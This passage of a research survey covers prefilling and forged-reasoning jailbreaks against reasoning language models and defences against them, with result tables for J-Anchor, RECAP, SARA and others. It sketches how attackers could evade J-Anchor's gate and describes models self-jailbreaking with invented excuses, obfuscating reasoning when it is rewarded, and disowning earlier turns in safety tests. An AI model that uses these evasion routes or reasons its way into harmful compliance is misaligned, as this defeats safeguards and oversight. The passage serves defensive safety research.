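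Both signals weakened as the prefill got longer, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, it had fallen to about the level seen with harmless requests, while the harmfulness signal remained higher. The model still seemed to represent the request as harmful after losing most of the refusal signal.

J-Anchor uses the signals from before the prefill to correct the later ones:

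1. It reads both signals at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, before any supplied text. Yang and colleagues call this the anchor.
2. It converts each signal to a score, which is its distance from the average for harmless text in standard deviations.
3. At three selected layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score. If the average of these exceeds 0.75, the defence switches on. This check is the gate.
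4. It sets a target for refusal, then edits the activations towards the target whenever refusal falls too low.

The refusal signal has several components, each with its own target. If r₀ is a component's score at the anchor, h₀ the harmfulness score there and r the component's current score, then

target = ρ × max(r₀, h₀)

correction ∝ max(target − r, 0)

The constant ρ was 2 for one model and 3 for the others. For example, if ρ is 3, r₀ is 1 and h₀ is 1.5, the target is 4.5. If r then falls to 0.5, J-Anchor corrects for a gap of 4 standard deviations. While the model reads the prefill, J-Anchor corrects any component below a positive target. Once the model is writing freely, J-Anchor corrects such a component only if it has also fallen below its anchor score.

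Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring refusal. But with ρ at 2 or 3, the target can be well above the original score, so the method can also strengthen refusal beyond its pre-attack level.

### Results at two prefill depths

The researchers tested four chat models with a short fixed prefill and with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by another model. The table gives attack success rates on all 313 StrongREJECT requests. The judge saw only the newly generated text.

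| Model | Prefill | No defence | AlphaSteer | ADA-RK | ADA-LP | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 65.2% | 20.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 tokens | 90.4% | 89.8% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Short | 82.7% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 500 tokens | 92.3% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Short | 77.3% | 56.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
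| Qwen3.5-4B | 500 tokens | 91.7% | 85.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Short | 67.7% | 43.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 tokens | 90.7% | 90.4% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

J-Anchor and both versions of ADA stopped most attacks at both depths. AlphaSteer helped against some short prefills but hardly at all against long ones, and most long attacks also succeeded against CAST and Refusal Vector. The comparison may be unfair to AlphaSteer, because its developers had published settings for only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, and Yang and colleagues had to adapt them for the other three.

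These results all concern prefilled answers. The researchers turned off thinking in both Qwen models, so the experiment does not show whether J-Anchor would work when someone prefills the reasoning. The method could run in that setting, because the anchor comes before the reasoning as well as the answer. But it would have to edit thousands of reasoning tokens, with unknown effects on safety and accuracy.

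### Over-refusal and accuracy

Yang and colleagues also measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless XSTest questions. They used two judges, the safety classifier WildGuard and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each cell gives their figures in that order.

| Model | No defence | ADA-RK | ADA-LP | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% | 16.0% / 15.6% |
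| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% | 6.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% | 5.6% / 5.2% |

With WildGuard as the judge, J-Anchor caused much less over-refusal than ADA-LP in three of the four models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, it caused slightly more in all four. The two judges' results are similar for J-Anchor but differ by up to 48 points for ADA-LP, so whether J-Anchor does better than ADA-LP depends on which judge is right. Human ratings of ADA-LP's answers would settle this. With either judge, J-Anchor caused less over-refusal than ADA-RK.

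With J-Anchor, every model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its original level on 100 mathematics problems from each of two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH500. With so few problems, a loss of several points could go undetected. ADA-LP lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 94% to 86% on GSM8K and from 92% to 80% on MATH500.

The gate seems to protect accuracy. When the researchers removed it from Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on MATH500, measured by exact answer matching, fell from 87% to 43%, although over-refusal rose only slightly. When they left the harmfulness signal out of the target, attacks with 500-token prefills succeeded on 20.8% of StrongREJECT requests instead of none.

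The direction of the edit may not matter in every model. When Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of correction along random directions, attacks with the longer prefill still succeeded on 59.1% of requests to Qwen3.5-4B, but on only 0.3% of requests to Gemma-4-E4B. Almost any edit of this kind may therefore be enough to disrupt the harmful answer in Gemma. A low attack success rate can also mean that the edit made the output incoherent, since incoherent text is not harmful.

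### Attacks on the gate

Yang and colleagues also tested J-Anchor on attacks that rewrite the user's message, using 100 StrongREJECT requests and Qwen3.5-4B. They used three methods to find effective wording against the undefended model, then tried the resulting prompts on the defended one. The most successful method was PAIR, in which another language model revises the prompt. Without a prefill, J-Anchor reduced PAIR's success rate from 58% to 21%. The attacker could not adapt to J-Anchor, so this test shows only how well existing attacks transfer.

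In a separate test, the attacker adapted to the target model's replies. It used Crescendo, which leads a model towards a harmful request over several turns. The attack succeeded 7% of the time with J-Anchor and 28% without it. With a 500-token prefill added, the rates were 14% with J-Anchor and 89% without it.

Nearly all the failures in the combined test came from conversations where the gate never switched on. It switched on in 84 of the 100 conversations, and only one of these ended in a harmful response. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful response.

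An attacker who knew about the defence would therefore probably try to keep the gate off by making the request look harmless at the anchor. Crescendo does this to some extent by approaching the subject gradually, but the researchers did not optimise prompts or prefills against the gate itself. Until someone does, the low success rates apply mainly to attackers who do not know how J-Anchor works. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also run it without J-Anchor.

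### Prefill awareness

A model that could recognise altered text in its own turn might need none of these additions. Wang and colleagues divide this ability into detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if, when asked, it correctly says that someone inserted the text. It resists the insertion if it returns to its usual answer, whether or not it mentions the inserted text.

They measured detection by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to altered and unaltered text:

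(share of altered text flagged + share of unaltered text accepted) / 2

Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 68% on insertions into its reasoning that opposed its preferences, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. Its interface did not allow edits to the real reasoning, so the researchers imitated a reasoning section in the visible reply.

Across the eight models in this test, detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08. The results for Opus 4.5 also depended on where the inserted text was:

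| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

A model can therefore detect a prefill and still follow it. However, these questions were about trivial preferences, and a model has more reason to resist inserted text that is harmful.

Detection depended mainly on the style of the inserted reasoning, while resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. When a different model rephrased the reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but did not consistently resist it more. Brůna and colleagues suggested that Claude Haiku 4.5 might have resisted their attacks because it recognised foreign text. Wang and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 detected inserted text at a rate above chance, which is consistent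 with this suggestion, but detection and resistance were only weakly linked, so the model may have resisted for other reasons.

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who kept adapting to avoid detection, but they found that models flagged insertions less often when the insertions imitated the model's own responses. The tailored prefills that Struppek and colleagues wrote for gpt-oss also imitated its reasoning, so the strongest attacks may be the hardest to detect.

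Warning models about possible prefills before they responded increased both detection and resistance, but it also led them to flag more unaltered text. If a service stopped a conversation whenever its model flagged text, these false positives would interrupt ordinary users.

Results were even less consistent in longer transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own programming work from other models' work, but close to chance on ordinary chats. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always denied writing the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the work had succeeded.

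To remove such cues, the researchers gave 14 models the same conversations and replaced individual assistant turns with text from other sources. Opus 4.6 was best at telling original turns from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when simply asked to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned a replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Using this ability as a defence would therefore require either asking the model a separate question about authorship or training it to act on what it detects.

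Better detection could also make safety tests less reliable. In one test, researchers gave models a transcript in which the assistant had already begun seriously harmful actions, and checked whether they would continue. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said when asked afterwards that it had not written the earlier turns. The researchers did not compare these answers with answers about genuine transcripts, so some may reflect a tendency to disown bad behaviour. If the model recognised that it had not written those turns, its refusal to continue would be weak evidence about what it would do after taking the first harmful steps itself.

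## Defences by safety training

Developers can also train the model itself to resist attacks. This defence is stored in the weights, so it still works when someone else runs an open-weight model, unless they train it away. Much of this training restores the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which learning to reason can weaken.

### How models talk themselves into complying

Many developers make a reasoning model by training a chat model on mathematics, science or code. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested nine such models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, alongside the chat models they came from. The chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests, and the reasoning models to 60–95%. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail.

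In 20–60% of the harmful cases, the chain of thought contained an excuse for helping, such as an assumption that the user was doing research or that the question was hypothetical, even though nobody had injected text or disguised the requests. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In most of these cases, the model had already written that the request was harmful. One of the models, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and its training data contained none of the common phrases from these excuses.

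To see how the excuses affected s1.1-7B, researchers built one direction in its activations for compliance and another for perceived harm. In 102 cases, they measured how both signals changed over a self-jailbreaking sentence, then had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm signal by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed neither by more than 0.2. Strengthening the perceived-harm signal after an excuse brought back refusals. An attacker's forged justification may affect a model similarly.

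Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found a milder effect in two Qwen2.5 chat models. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples and tested them on 300 harmful requests. The share of requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. A probe could still identify harmful requests from the hidden states, but a second probe could no longer predict whether the model would refuse.

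Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harm but no longer acted on it. Alternatively, the models may not yet have decided how to respond when the probe read their hidden states, because they now reasoned first.

Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-14B did not meet the researchers' criterion for this effect, which is that safety falls while reasoning ability holds up. So harmless reasoning training does not weaken refusal in every model. This fits the results of Cho and colleagues.

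### A remedy with 50 examples

Yong and Bach then retrained s1.1-7B from its chat model, adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the original 1,000 training examples. The added examples came from STAR-1, a dataset in which the chain of thought recalls a usage policy and applies it to the request. The attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT, from 92.1% to 14.6% with a prefilling attack, and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak. The model's scores in science and mathematics stayed about the same.

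A model based on Llama improved by similar amounts. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples did only slightly better on WildJailbreak, so the researchers suggest adding disguised requests to the training data instead of additional plain ones.

The model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but refused. The researchers found that the training had lowered its compliance signal. They did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model may also have become more likely to refuse those.

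### Deliberative alignment

STAR-1 follows deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first method to align reasoning models using curated chains of thought. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a capable reasoning model first receives a request together with the relevant safety policies, and writes a chain of thought and an answer that apply them. The developer then fine-tunes a model to produce the same chain of thought and answer from the request alone, so the model has to learn to identify the relevant policy and reason about it. Guan and colleagues trained the same reasoning model that had written the examples, while later researchers often trained a smaller one.

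Despite this training, H-CoT usually succeeded against o1 and o3-mini, and the forgeries by Ye and colleagues usually succeeded against o4-mini and the gpt-oss models. A model that has learned to look for and follow a policy may be especially vulnerable to an invented one. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same model with and without deliberative alignment.

### SafeChain and short refusals

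To make the SafeChain dataset, Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmless, and had the 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model respond to each five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard labelled all five responses safe, then picked one response at random. This left 40,000 examples. For comparison, they paired the same prompts with short, safe GPT-3.5 answers that contained no chain of thought. The table shows the results for R1-7B.

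| Fine-tuning | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | MATH-500 | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 63.4% | 39.6% |
| Short answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 62.2% | 14.5% |

SafeChain preserved the model's coding ability but left nearly half of its StrongREJECT responses unsafe. This may be partly because the filter removed 31% of the plainly worded harmful prompts and only 12% of the harmless ones, which left fewer training examples of the requests that the model's teacher had handled badly.

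Short answers made the model much safer but also made it lose most of its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Its score on the short problems in HumanEval rose, however. One possible explanation is that the model learned to skip its reasoning. Skipping reasoning also made the distilled DeepSeek models safer in the decoding tests by Jiang and colleagues.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, disputed the finding that SafeChain has no cost. They define the safety tax as the reasoning ability that a model loses through safety training, which *SAVeR²* (2026) later wrote as

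safety tax = reasoning score before − reasoning score after

whenever the score falls. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from either SafeChain or their own DirectRefusal dataset, which pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal. They averaged accuracy over AIME, MATH-500 and the science questions in GPQA, and measured harmful answers on 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

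| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Safety training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by about 7 points. Training on DirectRefusal lowered it by about 31, which left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from.

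Jiang and colleagues trained on all of SafeChain, in which more than half the prompts are harmless, while Huang and colleagues used only its plainly worded harmful prompts and went through them five times. The match between the data and the model also seems to matter. A distilled DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's responses, and when Huang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on them, its GPQA accuracy fell by only 1 point. It also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer.

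Later methods try to keep the training text close to the model's usual reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples while researchers steer it towards refusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions another approach, in which the parameters that matter most for reasoning are frozen during safety training.

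### Protecting refusal during reasoning training

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed protecting refusal while the model learns to reason, so that it would not need repair later. They first found a safety direction in the original chat model by comparing its activations for refusals with those for compliant replies. During reasoning training, they penalised any movement along this direction:

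loss = ordinary training loss + γ × average of d²

Here d is how far the activations at a given layer have moved along the safety direction since training began, and the average covers selected layers. The constant γ sets the penalty's strength. Because d is squared, the penalty applies to movement both towards and away from refusal.

| Model | Measure | Chat model | Reasoning training | With penalty |
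|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPQA accuracy | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA accuracy | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored safety without any examples of safety reasoning. Its effect on ability is less clear. Both models scored lower on GPQA than before they learned to reason, though with 448 questions the differences could be due to chance. The larger model's average on AIME 2024 rose from 10.4% to 15.0%.

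In the larger model, the penalty restored safety by making extended reasoning less common, so part of the gain may come from undoing what the training was meant to teach. In the smaller model, penalising seven layers failed because the movement continued in later layers, so the researchers extended the penalty to 14. They tested the method only on the two models that had shown the problem, and only with ordinary harmful requests.

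### Training on flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues designed RECAP to teach a model to recover once its reasoning has gone wrong, which none of the methods above does. RECAP uses reinforcement learning, but for some training prompts the model has to continue from a chain of thought that leads toward an inappropriate answer. Harmful requests come with unsafe reasoning from a weaker model, and harmless requests that sound dangerous come with reasoning from a model trained to refuse too much. The model being trained earns a high reward only if it abandons this reasoning and ends with an appropriate answer.

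For each prompt the model makes several attempts, and each attempt with reward R receives

advantage = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. It uses only the text the model wrote after the prefill, so the model does not learn to imitate the flawed reasoning. If every attempt at a prompt succeeds, the method discards the prompt because there is nothing to compare. Flawed prefills probably help by making the model fail on requests it would otherwise always refuse.

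The researchers trained on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without prefills. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. In the second column, the prefilled reasoning comes from a different model than the training prefills. The XSTest column measures helpfulness on harmless questions.

| Training | StrongREJECT, safe | With prefilled reasoning, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | XSTest | MATH-500 |
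|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| STAR-1 | 77.0% | 59.4% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 81.8% |
| SafeChain | 68.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% | 90.4% | 79.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no prefills | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |

The training runs in the last two rows used the same prompts and differed mainly in the prefills. Training with prefills cut unsafe answers to prefilled requests from about 65 of 313 to about 4, and the model also refused fewer harmless questions. A 14-billion-parameter model improved in the same way on the safety tests, but its XSTest results were no better with RECAP than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

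RECAP worked best when about half of the safety prompts had a prefill. When all of them did, the model became less safe than when only some did, apparently because it never practised starting its own reasoning. Prefills of up to 500 words helped, but 700-word prefills did worse. Safe prefills were worse than none, because the model could earn its reward by following them. Prefills from a small, unrelated Llama model worked as well for training Qwen3-4B as prefills from a related model.

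Peng and colleagues also tried two stronger attacks. When they replaced the whole chain of thought, 98.1% of the smaller model's answers were safe after RECAP training, compared with 70.3% after reinforcement learning without prefills. When they told the model to start again and repeated the flawed reasoning, up to three times, RECAP's score fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%. They call these attacks adaptive, but neither involved searching for text that works on a RECAP model. A gradient-based attack, which optimises meaningless text at the end of the request, still succeeded about 12% of the time.

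### Learning from the model's own mistakes

RECAP takes its flawed reasoning from other models and fixes it before training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that such a set cannot cover all the ways a model goes wrong, especially as those change during training. Their method collects the failures as they happen:

1. The model reasons about a training prompt while a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe.
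2. If two consecutive tokens are unsafe, the method cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores what came before, including that token.
3. The model later continues from this stored opening and earns a reward of 1 if it recovers and gives a safe answer.
4. When the store is full, new failures replace the oldest ones.

For harmless prompts, the answer also must not be a refusal. The method does not store failures from step 3, because stored failures could build on each other.

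Zhang and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 prompts. They report that these models recovered from unsafe reasoning better than models trained with RECAP, SafeChain or STAR-1, with the largest gains on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Practising on its own mistakes might also help a model resist forged reasoning that imitates its style, but their benchmarks did not include H-CoT. The model gets no practice recovering from unsafe reasoning that the guard misses.

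### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

RECAP and Self-ReSET reward the final answer, so a model can receive full reward after writing harmful reasoning. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured the share of responses in which the reasoning is safe and the answer unsafe, or the reverse. They count reasoning as safe if a guard model finds no harm in it, or if at least one sentence recognises the harmful intent and turns away from it.

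With prefilled reasoning on StrongREJECT, this share rose from 5.8% to 37.4% in Gemma4-8B and from 2.6% to 33.2% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Gemma's answers stayed almost as safe as before, at 97.4%, so the prefilling mostly harmed its reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b the share rose only from 0% to 1.6%. It fell slightly in the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, from 26.2% to 25.6%, although the researchers say that it rose in every model.

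Harmful reasoning followed by a refusal has been called "deceptive safety alignment". The measurements don't establish deception, because a model can produce harmful reasoning and then refuse without deceiving anyone. The harmful reasoning still matters if an attacker can read it or if the model can use tools while it reasons.

To reduce the disagreement, Zhou and colleagues developed SARA, which also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request,

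reward = ½ × C × (1 − k / N) + ½ × A

C and A are safety scores from 0 to 1 for the chain of thought and the answer. N is the number of sentences in the chain, and k is the number before the first one that recognises and rejects the harm. If the third sentence of a ten-sentence chain is the first to do this, k is 2 and the factor is 0.8. If no sentence does, k equals N and even a perfectly safe answer earns only 0.5. Half of the training prompts have flawed prefills, as in RECAP.

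The researchers compared SARA with earlier methods on two distilled DeepSeek models. SafePath, an earlier method, trains a model to begin its reasoning with a fixed safety statement. "Aware" is the share of chains in which the model recognised and rejected the harm after a prefill. Each cell shows the result for the 8-billion-parameter model, then the 14-billion-parameter one.

| Training | Prefilled reasoning, safe answers | Prefilled reasoning, aware | H-CoT, safe answers |
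|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% / 53.7% | 53.4% / 32.9% | 16% / 16% |
| STAR-1 | 88.2% / 47.3% | 35.5% / 32.9% | 14% / 18% |
| SafeChain | 80.8% / 63.6% | 23.6% / 37.7% | 24% / 24% |
| SafePath | 81.5% / 61.7% | 27.2% / 34.5% | 22% / 14% |
| RECAP | 99.4% / 99.0% | 57.8% / 70.9% | 50% / 56% |
| SARA | 97.4% / 95.9% | 75.1% / 77.0% | 52% / 56% |

STAR-1's reasoning about written policies gave no measurable protection against H-CoT. RECAP and SARA helped a great deal without training on H-CoT, though the attack still succeeded about half the time. If the researchers used the 50 requests that Kuo and colleagues wrote, each request changes the success rate by 2 percentage points, and only the improvements from RECAP and SARA are clearly larger than chance would explain.

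SARA did better than RECAP on reasoning, but its answers after a prefill were slightly less safe. The judge that supplied part of SARA's reward also gave the "aware" scores, so models trained with SARA may have learned to write sentences that this judge scores highly. A simpler reward, based only on the overall safety of the reasoning, did almost as well on consistency. With this reward, 84.4% of the 8-billion-parameter model's responses were consistent, compared with 85.3% for SARA, and 99.4% of its answers after a prefill were safe.

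Rewarding the chain of thought may also make it less reliable for monitoring. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained this way can learn to obfuscate their reasoning. A model might write a safe-looking chain while its answer depends on something else, and it would still score better on their measure.

### Which methods faced injected reasoning

Researchers tested most of these methods on ordinary harmful requests first, and other teams often ran the injection tests later.

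| Training | Prefilled reasoning | Imitated reasoning in a user message |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | gpt-oss resisted general prefills but not tailored ones | Attacks usually succeeded |
| STAR-1, SafeChain and SafePath | From a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain in safe answers | No clear gain |
| 50 STAR-1 examples | Large gain against one prefilling attack | Not tested |
| Safety-direction penalty | Not tested | Not tested |
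| Length-controlled safety training | Not tested | Not tested |
| RECAP | Nearly all answers safe | About half of answers safe |
| Self-ReSET | Better recovery reported | Not among its benchmarks |
| SARA | Nearly all answers safe | About half of answers safe |

A high score on ordinary requests does not reliably predict the scores in the other columns. In tests by Peng and colleagues, reinforcement learning without prefills made 96.8% of the smaller model's answers to ordinary requests safe, but one in five became unsafe when the reasoning began with flawed text.

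Training without prefills can also improve resistance to them, though less reliably. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the average success rate of attacks that prefill the answer from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but attacks on Llama3-8B still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time. The paper suggests that some models may need training on prefills.

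The results for RECAP and SARA come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Neither team tested forgeries written in the trained model's own style, although the attacks by Ye and colleagues were effective because they matched the target model's style. RECAP changes how a model reasons, so an attacker would have to study the new style first. Until someone tries such an attack, the figure of about half for H-CoT is better treated as an upper estimate of how well these models would resist a determined attacker.
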